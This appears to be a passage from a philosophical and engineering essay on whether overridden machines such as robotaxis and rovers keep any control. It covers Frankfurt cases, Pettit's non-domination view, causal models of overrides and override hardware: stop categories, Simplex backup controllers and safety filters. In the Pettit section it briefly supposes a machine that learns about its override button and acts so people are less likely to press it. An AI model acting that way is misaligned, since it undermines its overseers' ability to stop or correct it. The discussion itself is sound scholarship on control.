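His example is a committee vote. If he intends to vote "yes", he raises his arm at the right moment. Without the intention he wouldn't raise it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances he would raise it again. But if a neighbour seized his wrist and lifted it, his arm would go up whether or not he intended to vote "yes".

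The robotaxi at the construction site can be in either position. Suppose it passes the cones on the left. To find out whether its planner's decision was the difference-making cause, one should hold the operator's behaviour fixed and vary the decision.

If a remote driver is steering, the planner's decision fails both tests and the driver's intention passes both. When the driver steers left, the car would go left even if the planner had selected right, and the planner can't make the car go left by selecting left while the driver is steering right.

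Even if the planner had also selected left, the car's movement would still be externally determined, because a different decision by the planner would have changed nothing. If the operator and the software agree throughout a log, one therefore can't tell from it which of them was in control. Agreement can also hide the operator's role, because the car would still have gone left if the operator had been absent. To reveal that role, one has to imagine the operator still in control but steering somewhere else.

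Suppose instead that the operator draws a path past the cones, and the software has to follow it but chooses the speed and when to brake for obstacles. The planner's decision then fails the tests for the route but passes them for the speed. The operator's choice explains why the car went left rather than right, while the software's choice explains why it went at walking pace rather than faster.

The case is harder when the planner may reject the operator's answer. The operator reports that the cones close the right lane, and the planner considers this and selects left. The planner's decision passes both tests, but the report may pass them too, since the car might have waited without it. The two causes are compatible, because the report led to the decision and the decision led to the movement. List remarks that giving people information and motivation usually influences them more effectively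 than acting directly on their brains. Such influence works through a person's beliefs and goals, so it leaves their causal control in place.

How much the planner contributes depends on whether it would ever reject the operator's answer. If it accepts every answer, the operator can choose the route by choosing what to report. One can test this by giving the same answer in a different scene, for example with a cyclist in the left lane. If the car waits, its decision depends on something besides the operator's answer.

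This kind of steering through information is close to what worried Dennett. He quoted the writer Sam Harris, who had said, "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett agreed but added that loving one's strings includes protecting them from would-be puppeteers, which requires some privacy of thought. An operator who knew exactly how the planner would respond to every possible answer could guide the car anywhere by choosing which true statements to give it. Dennett concluded only that an agent should not expose its thinking to those who would exploit it, not that it has to be completely unpredictable.

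In the last case, the operator orders a stop. The car stops regardless of what the planner had selected, so the planner's decision no longer determines whether the car moves. But the operator hasn't chosen left or right either, so the stop signal removes the planner's control over the route without giving it to anyone else.

| Intervention | Does the route depend on the planner's choice? | What the car still settles |
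|---|---|---|
| Remote steering | No | Nothing about the route; perhaps emergency braking, if that stays active |
| Imposed path | No | Speed, and when to brake for obstacles |
| Answer that the planner may reject | Yes | Route, speed and whether to go at all |
| Stop | No, since the car takes no route | How it brakes, and perhaps where it comes to rest |

### Losing a capacity and being unable to use it

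A car under remote steering doesn't control its present movement. If the car had any free will on List's account, it doesn't necessarily lose it while the operator is steering, because List defines free will as a capacity, and one can have a capacity without being able to use it. For example, a pianist still knows how to play when someone has locked the piano.

The planner may keep running during the takeover and selecting routes that never reach the motors. If the car resumes choosing its own route as soon as the operator releases control, without repair or reprogramming, then the override only prevented it from using its capacity to choose. If the operator had deleted the planner, the car would have lost that capacity. Cutting the planner's power is somewhere in between, because the planner can't select anything while it is off but needs only power to start again.

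The movements a remote driver produces also shouldn't count as evidence about what the car's decisions can control, since they aren't the car's actions. They are more like the movement of List's arm when somebody else lifts it. To find out whether the car meets List's condition, an investigator would have to look at what it does when nobody is steering it.

This distinction gets less clear the longer the prevention lasts. If an engineer permanently disconnected a car's planner from the motors but left it running, one could say that the planner kept its capacity but would never use it again, or that the car as a whole had lost the capacity because the planner was no longer part of what moved it. McCarthy's movable cut allows both descriptions. The first seems better for an engineer deciding whether to reconnect a wire or write a new planner, and the second for a buyer who wants to know what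 the car can do.

### Overrides in causal models

Causal models make the difference between these interventions more precise. In a structural causal model, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables and perhaps random noise. An intervention, written do(*Y* = *y*), replaces the equation for *Y* with the fixed value *y* and leaves the other equations unchanged.

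The formula *a* = π(*x*, *g*) treats the action that a machine selects and the action that it carries out as the same thing. Since an override separates them, the model needs a variable *d* for the decision. If *x* is the planner's estimate of the scene, *w* its sensor data and *r* the operator's report, the car follows these equations:

*x* = *f*(*w*, *r*)

*d* = π(*x*, *g*)

*a* = *d*

A remote driver who steers left performs do(*a* = left). This deletes the last equation, which linked the decision to the movement. The planner may still compute *d* = wait, but changing *d* no longer affects *a*.

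An intruder who instead set the observation, by writing "right lane closed" directly into the planner's estimate, would intervene on *x*. That deletes the first equation and leaves the other two, so the planner still selects the action, though from an estimate that someone else has imposed. An honest operator only supplies a value for *r*, which the function *f* still weighs against the sensor data.

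Changing the policy replaces π with another function π′. All the links remain, so the car still determines its action internally, but the decision-maker is no longer quite the same.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use such models to work out which parts of a system are agents. They distinguish ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which represent how the ordinary ones depend on each other. In these terms, the remote driver intervenes on an ordinary variable, and the programmer who replaces π intervenes on a mechanism variable.

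The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is only 0.3. If someone then changes the arrangement so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change switches to left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.7, while one that doesn't know keeps choosing right and its probability falls to 0.3.

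In this example, someone could override the mouse by picking it up and putting it in the left-hand square. This sets the mouse's position without changing its choice or its rule for choosing. The mouse could not adapt if someone did this once without warning, but if it happened in every trial, the mouse could learn that its choice had no effect, and its rule might change as well. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made after an agent has settled its policy from those it can take into account beforehand.

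Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, had already added overrides to a standard model of machines that learn from rewards. In their model, a supervisor can step in, so the machine may execute a different action from the one its policy specified. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a decision that affects the world only through another variable, the possibly overridden decision. This is the same separation as between *d* and *a*.

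Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. This definition makes the effect of changing a policy harder to interpret. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are one. Similarly, most learned policies that no longer change aren't agents by themselves. The agent is the whole training process, including whatever would produce a new policy if the world worked differently. So if a company retrains a car that has such a fixed policy, it is misleading to say that an outsider has altered an agent, because the retraining is part of the process that made the system an agent. A planner that recalculates its route when it learns that a road is icy is more plausibly an agent by itself.

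*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm can find an agent in a model that includes mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them. This weakness in the method matters for borderline cases. The paper replaces the yes-or-no result with a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is.

### Partial control

Control over a series of actions can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between left and right, each with probability one half, and an operator overrides it 10 per cent of the time. The operator picks the moments and the commands without regard to the machine's choices. How much does the machine's movement then depend on its choice?

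Information theory gives one answer. A fair two-way choice contains one bit of information, the amount needed to settle one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When nobody overrides the machine, its movement reveals the whole bit. When the operator does override it, the movement reveals nothing about what the machine had chosen. For someone who knows which actions the operator overrode, the average is

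(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9 bits.

An observer without that record learns less. If the operator's commands are also evenly split between left and right, half of the overridden movements match the machine's choice by chance, so choice and movement agree 95 per cent of the time. The movement gives only about 0.71 bits of information about the choice. The machine has the same amount of control in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the observer knows.

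The figure also does not show which decisions the operator took over. A machine might keep 90 per cent of its choices but lose every important one. A machine that always chose left would have a figure of zero, even if nobody ever overrode it, because there would be no variation in its choices for its movement to reveal.

The calculation depends on the operator's commands being unrelated to the machine's choices. If the operator, during overrides, always ordered the opposite of what the machine had selected, anyone with the record could infer every choice from the movement. The figure would rise to a full bit, although the machine's choices would be carried out no more often than before. Measuring control rather than information requires holding the operator's command fixed and varying the machine's choice, as with the car at the cones. The movement then changes with the choice in 90 per cent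 of cases and stays the same in the other 10.

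## Do an unused override and earlier programming also take freedom away?

In the overrides described so far, somebody sends a signal and the machine's movement no longer depends on its own choice. But outsiders can also have power over an action without doing anything at the time. An operator may stand ready to take over and never need to, or a programmer may have settled years earlier what the machine will choose. Philosophers have debated the human versions of both cases. They usually ask whether the person is still morally responsible, because many think of free will as the kind of control that responsibility requires.

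### The watcher who never intervenes

Most philosophers once accepted that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

Frankfurt began with threats. Suppose Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts purely from fear, Frankfurt would not hold him responsible. But Jones might act only on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have moved him if he had decided otherwise. Frankfurt would then hold him fully responsible, because the threat did not influence what he did.

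A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a watcher called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will force the decision by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. He can tell because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it unreasonable to excuse him on that ground, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

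Frankfurt proposed a weaker principle, that a person isn't responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He added in a footnote that a programmed machine could replace Black, for readers who thought the example depended on a human manipulator.

One can also put a machine in Jones's place. Suppose an operator wants a driverless car to pass some traffic cones on the left, and will take over if its planner selects anything else. With *d* again for the planner's decision and *a* for the car's movement, let *o* be 1 if the operator takes over and 0 if not:

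*o* = 0 if *d* = left, otherwise 1

*a* = *d* if *o* = 0, otherwise left

The car goes left whatever *d* is. But when the planner selects left, *o* is 0 and the planner's signal drives the motors. The movement then fits neither definition. It isn't externally determined, because no outside signal produced it, and it isn't internally determined, because a different decision would have led to the same movement.

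The planner passes List's test for causal control if one holds fixed what the operator did, which was nothing, because a change in the planner's decision then changes the car's movement. But it fails if one holds fixed what the operator was prepared to do. Frankfurt's argument supports the first choice for explaining what actually made the car go left. A safety engineer who wants to know whether the car could have ended up in the right-hand lane needs the second.

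### Guidance control and regulative control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's point with the example of a learner driver in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The learner steers to the right in a car with dual controls, and her instructor leaves his own controls alone. He would have turned the car to the right himself if she had started to go any other way. The learner steers the car, though she can't make it go anywhere else.

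Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, describes a version without an instructor. A driver turns right in a car with a hidden fault that would send it right even if he tried to steer elsewhere. Since he only tries to turn right, the steering works normally. He has *guidance control*, because he actually guides the car, but he lacks *regulative control*, the power to guide it differently. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (1999) writes that people can control their behaviour "without having control over it".

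Fischer and Ravizza's full definition is more demanding, as Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism, where "mechanism" means roughly the way in which the action comes about. The test is what the agent would do if the mechanism stayed the same but the reasons changed. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. In at least one possible situation, the agent must also recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. For example, someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should be able to recognise a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it. If she could recognise this but not that $6 million was also too much, her pattern would not be understandable.

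This test keeps the mechanism the same, so it leaves out whatever Black or the driving instructor would have done. An engineer could run a similar test on a car in simulation by switching off the remote link and putting a cyclist in the left lane. If the planner then waits, its original choice of left depended on the state of the lane. But such a car would still not meet the moral part of the definition, because braking for a cyclist does not require recognising that it would be wrong to hurt one.

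Todd and Tognazzini offer a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza's definition. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, not yours. His mechanism responds to reasons in general, so the definition seems to make him responsible, although he could not have recognised the reason that mattered. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern of recognition is incoherent, they must also excuse him when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini think the account should be repaired rather than abandoned, perhaps by requiring that the agent can recognise the reason actually present. Driving software could have a similar blind spot. A planner that responded to everything except one kind of trailer might do well over thousands of test scenes and still be unable to respond to one of those trailers in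 front of it.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) use the idea to work out what *human* control requires in "dual-mode" vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. Whether the vehicle controls itself is a different question, since a car could respond reliably to people's reasons without having any of its own.

Failures to act raise a further problem. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer describes John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. In a case Fischer takes from Randolph Clarke, Sam forgets his promise to babysit while a scientist stands ready to stop him from remembering. Sam seems responsible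 for not turning up. According to Clarke, the cases differ because nothing would have prevented Sam from keeping his promise if he had remembered it, whereas John would have failed however hard he tried.

An ordinary stop button is more like the sharks than the scientist because it blocks the attempt, not the decision. Suppose a car waits at the cones because its planner chose to, and an operator would have stopped it if it had moved off. The car would have stayed where it was whatever the planner chose.

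### Does a small alternative remain?

Frankfurt's examples are still controversial. According to Fischer's *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (2012), some journals had decided not to publish any more articles about them. In Fischer's version, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain, and a computer will use it to make Jones vote for Obama if he shows any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones votes for Obama on his own, so the computer doesn't intervene.

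According to the "flicker of freedom" reply, the device needs some prior sign to react to, and Jones could have avoided producing that sign or, in other versions, produced a different one. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that he therefore had a slight alternative. Fischer answers that it is too slight to matter. If alternatives make people responsible, they must at least involve voluntary behaviour, and an involuntary sign such as a twitch doesn't.

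Robert Kane and David Widerker objected with a dilemma about how the sign is connected to the choice. If the sign doesn't determine the choice, Jones can show the sign Black hopes for and still begin to choose otherwise. If it does, the story assumes determinism, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible.

Fischer resists both halves of the dilemma. Where the choice is undetermined, he is hopeful about the "buffer zone" cases developed by David Hunt and Derk Pereboom. In these cases, Jones could decide otherwise only after taking an earlier step, such as paying closer attention to moral reasons, and the device would react to that step. Where the choice is determined, Fischer at first asks the reader to accept only that *if* Jones isn't responsible, this is not because he lacks alternatives. Determinism might still undermine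 responsibility in some other way.

Even this conclusion may not persuade someone who finds the original principle obvious. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, argues that Frankfurt stories "will not and should not change our minds" if we start from common sense. Compatibilists don't need the stories if they can explain how someone could have done otherwise in a deterministic world.

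List keeps alternatives among his conditions for free will, partly because people ordinarily think of a free choice as a fork in the road, and partly because a definition without alternatives invites the charge that it waters free will down. On his conditions, a watcher who removed every other option would seem to make the choice unfree, even if he never intervened. But the operator at the cones only keeps the car from moving any other way and doesn't remove the planner's options. The planner could have chosen to go right, and a log would have recorded that choice before the operator took over.

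To take the choice itself away, the operator would have to act before the planner finished choosing. This is conceivable with software, because the operator could run an exact copy of the program on the same inputs, slightly ahead of the car, and alter the planner's scores whenever the copy chose to go right. The copy would predict the choice more reliably than any twitch, but only because the program is deterministic. A critic could then use the second half of the Kane-Widerker dilemma to argue that the planner never had an alternative for the operator to remove.

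### A power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in his choices, that is, without having to consider his interests or opinions, even if that power is never used. A familiar example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because he does as he likes only with the master's permission.

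Frankfurt and Pettit needn't disagree about Black. Jones may be fully responsible for what he does and still live at Black's mercy. Frankfurt wanted to know why Jones acted as he did, while Pettit's theory is about people's positions in relation to each other.

The theory fits a machine with a stop button well in one respect. The operator can press the button without the machine's agreement, so the machine goes on deciding only as long as people allow it to, even if nobody has pressed the button for ten years. But the same is true of all delegated authority that people can take back at will. Pettit's criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a rover that may choose its own route from one that may choose almost nothing, if both have the button.

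Other parts of the theory apply less easily to machines. Domination is bad for people partly because it changes how they live. A slave, for example, has to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep his own opinions to himself. A car whose software contains no representation of the override button drives the same way as it would if there were no button. If a machine did learn about its button and chose actions that made people less likely to press it, the unused power would affect its behaviour, and the comparison with the slave would be closer.

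It is also unclear whether the power over the machine is arbitrary. For Pettit, interference that has to respect the interests of the person it affects isn't domination. Companies may have strict rules about when an operator can stop a car, but these protect passengers and pedestrians, and it is doubtful that the car has interests. Non-domination is a reasonable way to describe how secure a machine's delegated authority is, but the existence of a stop button isn't evidence that the machine has a will.

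### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

Pereboom argues that determinism undermines responsibility directly, whether or not responsibility requires alternatives. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each case earlier causes determine Plum's decision, but he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. For example, he isn't acting on an irresistible urge, and he would have decided differently if he'd had certain other reasons.

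In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason about what to do. The button uses radio-like technology to make his reasoning more egoistic, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. In Case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, with the same result. In Case 3, his family and community trained him as a child to reason that way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

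Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs in a relevant way from the next, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he concludes that manipulation by another agent is no different from causation by factors outside the agent.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006), nobody interferes with the agent after conception. In a deterministic universe, the goddess Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom because she wants a particular action to happen thirty years later. She has calculated that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform it. Ernie grows up normally and reasons well. If he does not act freely, and his zygote is not relevantly different from any other in a deterministic universe, then nobody in such a universe acts freely.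 Mele presented the argument without committing himself to the claim that Ernie is unfree.

Mickelson divides arguments of this type into three steps. The first is a counterexample in which a manipulated person meets the compatibilist's conditions but isn't free. The second generalises from that person to everyone in a deterministic universe, and the third explains why determinism removes freedom. The main replies to Pereboom concern the first two steps.

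Michael McKenna rejected the counterexample in *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008). He grants that the cases are alike but reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the ordinary person in Case 4. It isn't obvious that this person lacks responsibility, so if the cases are alike, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in Case 1. His reply requires taking seriously the idea that a man can be responsible for a murder moments after scientists altered his brain by radio. Pereboom's opponents and supporters may simply disagree about which case gives the more trustworthy intuition.

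In a soft-line reply, the critic instead points to a relevant difference between the cases. *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (Demetriou 2010) defends a reply of this kind. Some critics think that direct manipulation destroys agency, so that Plum doesn't act in Case 1. Whether it does depends on the details. In an older version of Case 1, the neuroscientists had created Plum and could manipulate him directly. A version with a single push towards selfishness is harder to dismiss, because ordinary experiences also change people's reasoning briefly without ending their agency.

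That objection is even weaker against Case 2 or the zygote argument, where nobody interferes at the time of the action. If a lightning strike had produced a zygote identical to Ernie's by chance, the resulting man would have had the same thoughts and performed the same action. Critics can point out that Ernie unknowingly carries out Diana's plan, but it is difficult to see why her intentions would give him less control over his action than this man has.

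Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own offers another possible difference. On Fischer's account, people make their way of deciding their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves certain beliefs about their agency and its effects. Victims of secret mind control, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*, don't own the practical reasoning that produces their actions. This could explain why Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, since he has never taken responsibility for reasoning that scientists alter by radio. It helps less with Ernie, who could grow up with all the beliefs about himself that taking responsibility involves.

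### Programs, uploads, updates and retraining

Like Ernie, every machine was built by somebody for a purpose. But Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, and programmers rarely know that about their machines. If they fix a rover's software at launch, they decide how it will respond to rocks in general, but not which way it will turn at a rock nobody has seen yet. By Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling, the programmers are among the causes of the turn, but the software on the rover controls it.

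This changes if the programmers know the surroundings exactly. On a test track where every obstacle is fixed in place, they could run the program in advance and adjust it until the machine turned left at the third cone. They would then have something close to Diana's control over that turn, even if the same program later ran on open ground. So whether programmers control a particular action can depend on what they know, even if nothing inside the machine differs. McKenna's argument suggests that the machine has the same control on the track as on open ground. Pereboom could agree, but add that in both places the machine lacks the kind of control needed for moral responsibility.

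A mission team that uploads a command sequence every day has more control than a launch crew, because it sees the results of one day's driving before it writes the next day's commands. If the sequence sets each turn of the wheels, it replaces the rover's decisions as completely as live commands would, even if its author is asleep when the rover carries it out. But the team can't correct anything during the day, so it can set every wheel movement and still not control where the rover ends up, for instance if the wheels slip on sand.

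A software update is most like Case 2, except that it can come during the machine's working life and as often as the company likes. An update that makes cars leave more room around cyclists will affect thousands of decisions that nobody at the company foresaw. An update that makes a particular car turn left at a particular junction this afternoon is closer to Case 1, and is in effect an override written as code. The planner still computes the turn, so the action counts as internally determined, but the company selected the result. Most updates fall between these two. A company can control its cars' policy over several months, without controlling any single turn, by watching how they drive and issuing another update when it dislikes what it sees.

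Retraining is more like the upbringing in Case 3. Engineers choose the examples and decide what counts as success, but they don't write the resulting rule and often can't predict how the car will act in a new scene. They usually have less control over individual actions than they would if they wrote an explicit rule. They can regain some control by testing and retraining the policy, or by adding examples of one junction until the car behaves there as they want.

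Fischer's ownership condition doesn't help to rank these methods. A rover presumably has no beliefs about its own agency, so by this condition its launch program is no more its own than the latest update. A weaker condition would count a policy as the machine's own if it developed from the machine's experience. Retraining a car on its own drives would meet this condition, and installing a rewritten file would not. But an engineer who selects which drives to use can still shape the resulting policy, much as Plum's community shaped him through training.

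## How is an override built into a machine?

In the causal model of a remote takeover, the driver's command deletes one equation, *a* = *d*, which linked the machine's decision to its movement. In a real machine, that link is a chain of parts. A planner selects a route, a controller turns the route into speeds and steering angles, and power electronics drive the motors. Engineers can install an override anywhere along the chain. An override close to the motors acts quickly and can work even when the software has crashed, but it can do little except stop the machine. An override further from the motors lets a person tell the machine what to do instead, but more parts have to work before the command takes effect.

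### Cutting the power and stopping under control

The simplest override cuts the power to the motors. This is a category 0 stop under IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they brake the machine and lose it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override every other function in every mode, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger.

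The choice between categories 0 and 1 affects whether the path the software selected still determines where a robot arm comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop the arm keeps to the path until it stands still. ABB's IRC5 robot controller allows about one second for a category 1 stop before it removes the power, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

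### A switch between competing commands

A person who wants the machine to do something other than stop has to get a command to the motors ahead of the machine's own. Engineers use the word arbitration for the rule that settles which of several competing commands reaches the motors. The simplest rule is a priority switch. If *h* is the human command and *o* is again 1 during a takeover, then

*a* = *h* if *o* = 1, otherwise *d*.

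The designer still has to decide what happens if *o* is 1 but no human command arrives, perhaps because the radio link has dropped. The switch could repeat the last command, stop the machine or give control back to the planner.

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) used a time limit for a similar problem inside a robot at MIT. He built the robot's control system in layers, a design he called the subsumption architecture. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats each obstacle the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away. When the total force becomes significant, a module called Runaway sends a command to the module that turns the robot. The next layer makes the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds, and a module called Avoid adjusts that heading to steer the robot away from obstacles.

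Runaway and Avoid can both send commands to the turning module, so Brooks ran an extra wire from Avoid to that module's input. A message on this wire replaces Runaway's message and blocks any others from Runaway for a fixed time. Brooks called this suppression. He also used inhibition, in which an extra wire blocks a module's output for a fixed time without supplying a replacement. Runaway keeps computing commands throughout, and if Avoid stops sending messages, Runaway's commands get through again once the time runs out. The robot therefore still avoids obstacles if the upper layer fails.

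No person takes part in this override. Avoid's command comes from outside Runaway's decision process but inside the robot, so an override can come from within the machine. Brooks's robot also shows that people can direct a machine without overriding it. When only the lowest layer was running, two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives. They chose where it went, but Runaway selected every movement.

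### The backup controller

The Simplex architecture puts a priority switch between two controllers in the same machine. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler controller that guarantees safety but performs less well, and a decision module that monitors the machine's state and the first controller's proposed actions. If those actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, the module switches to the simpler controller, and it switches back when the machine is safe and stable. Engineers can then use a high-performance controller that they cannot fully verify, such as a large neural network, because they only need to verify the simpler controller and the decision module.

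The decision module has to switch while there is still time to recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. A car that travels at speed *v* and can slow down by *b* metres per second every second needs a distance of

*v*² / 2*b*

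to stop. The backup controller must take over before the distance to the wall falls below this figure. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. Designers commonly shrink this set by a margin for how much the state can change in one time step, and switch when the machine leaves the smaller set.

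The main controller can also be a person, whose commands a machine overrides. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor called to him three times over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

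The pilot otherwise keeps final control, because he can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. That order helped pilots accept the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them with no protection. In a 1995 study of when an intervention would feel unnecessary, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up at their own comfort limit. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

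### What a delay costs

A remote command takes time to reach the motors, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime. During a half-second lag, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour and 6.7 metres at 30 miles per hour.

The vehicle then has to brake. If it slows down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 2 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and another 18 from 30, for total distances of about 4.2 and 24.7 metres. The half-second lag more than doubles the stopping distance at the lower speed but adds only a little over a third at the higher one, because braking distance increases faster with speed than the distance covered during the lag. These totals leave out the time a person needs to notice the danger and decide. For these reasons, designers put the fastest overrides on board and leave slower decisions, such as which way to go round a blocked road,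 to remote operators.

### Safety filters

A switch replaces a command completely, even if a small change would have made it safe. A safety filter instead carries out the permitted command that is closest to the requested one. If *q* is the requested command and *S*(*x*) is the set of commands that keep the machine safe in situation *x*, then

*a* = the *u* in *S*(*x*) that makes ‖*u* − *q*‖² smallest.

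The double bars measure the distance between two commands. Suppose an operator asks a robot to move at 5 metres per second when any speed above 3 is unsafe. The filter sends 3, the closest safe speed, to the motors. It does the same for any request above 3, but passes a request for 2 through unchanged. The filter therefore narrows the operator's decision without replacing it. It can do the same to a planner's decision, because the formula doesn't depend on where the request comes from.

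*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter of this kind with one that leaves the driver alone until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. Eighty-three people drove in a car-racing simulator. The smoother filter made driving safer than no assistance did, without reducing the drivers' sense of agency, and drivers reported more agency, comfort and satisfaction than with the last-moment takeover. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on 66 people in a simulated environment and found improvements in workload, trust and perceived control.

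Perceived control is different from the causal control in List's third condition. A driver may feel fully in control of a car even though its filter slightly alters many of her commands. Comparing logs of the requested and executed commands would reveal how often this happens. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports such a measurement for a remotely operated robot, whose filter changed the operator's command in 8.45 per cent of eligible control cycles in one test condition and 26.78 per cent in another. We can infer little about ordinary work from these rates, because in every attempt the operator deliberately moved towards the wrong switch to test the filter.

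### Blending human and machine commands

In shared control by blending, the motors receive a weighted average of the two commands:

*a* = α*h* + (1 − α)*d*, where α is between 0 and 1.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that a priority switch is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) sets α at 0.5, so the operator's joypad and the robot's obstacle-avoidance software contribute equally to the robot's velocity. Blending has been especially popular for powered wheelchairs, whose users may steer imprecisely but want to stay in control.

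Averaging can turn two good decisions into a collision. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, −1 means steering left of it and +1 means steering right. The machine selects −1 and the person selects +1. With equal weights,

*a* = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0,

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either command would have been safe alone. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to the fact that the software settles on a single best course before the averaging begins. It throws away its other good options, including the one on the person's side. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation even when the simulated human steered almost perfectly.

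This case also complicates the test for causal control. Both decisions affected the vehicle's movement, because it would have moved differently if either party had chosen differently. But the vehicle drove straight ahead, which neither party had chosen.

A safety filter avoids the problem if it works on the person's command rather than on the average. If only steering values below −0.6 or above +0.6 clear the obstacle, the filter leaves a request for +1 unchanged and raises +0.2 to just over +0.6. The calculation is harder because the permitted commands form two separate ranges. Chaubey and colleagues handle this with yes-or-no variables that represent the sides of the obstacle, so the person can still switch sides. A request for exactly 0 is equally far from both ranges, so the designer would need another rule to choose between them.

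### Vetoes and new goals

A person can also intervene before the machine starts to move, by rejecting its plan. The designer has to specify what the machine does after a veto. If it waits, the veto works like a stop signal. If it proposes its next-best plan, a person with unlimited vetoes can make the decision for the machine by rejecting every plan except the one they want. With five possible routes, for example, four vetoes leave only the fifth.

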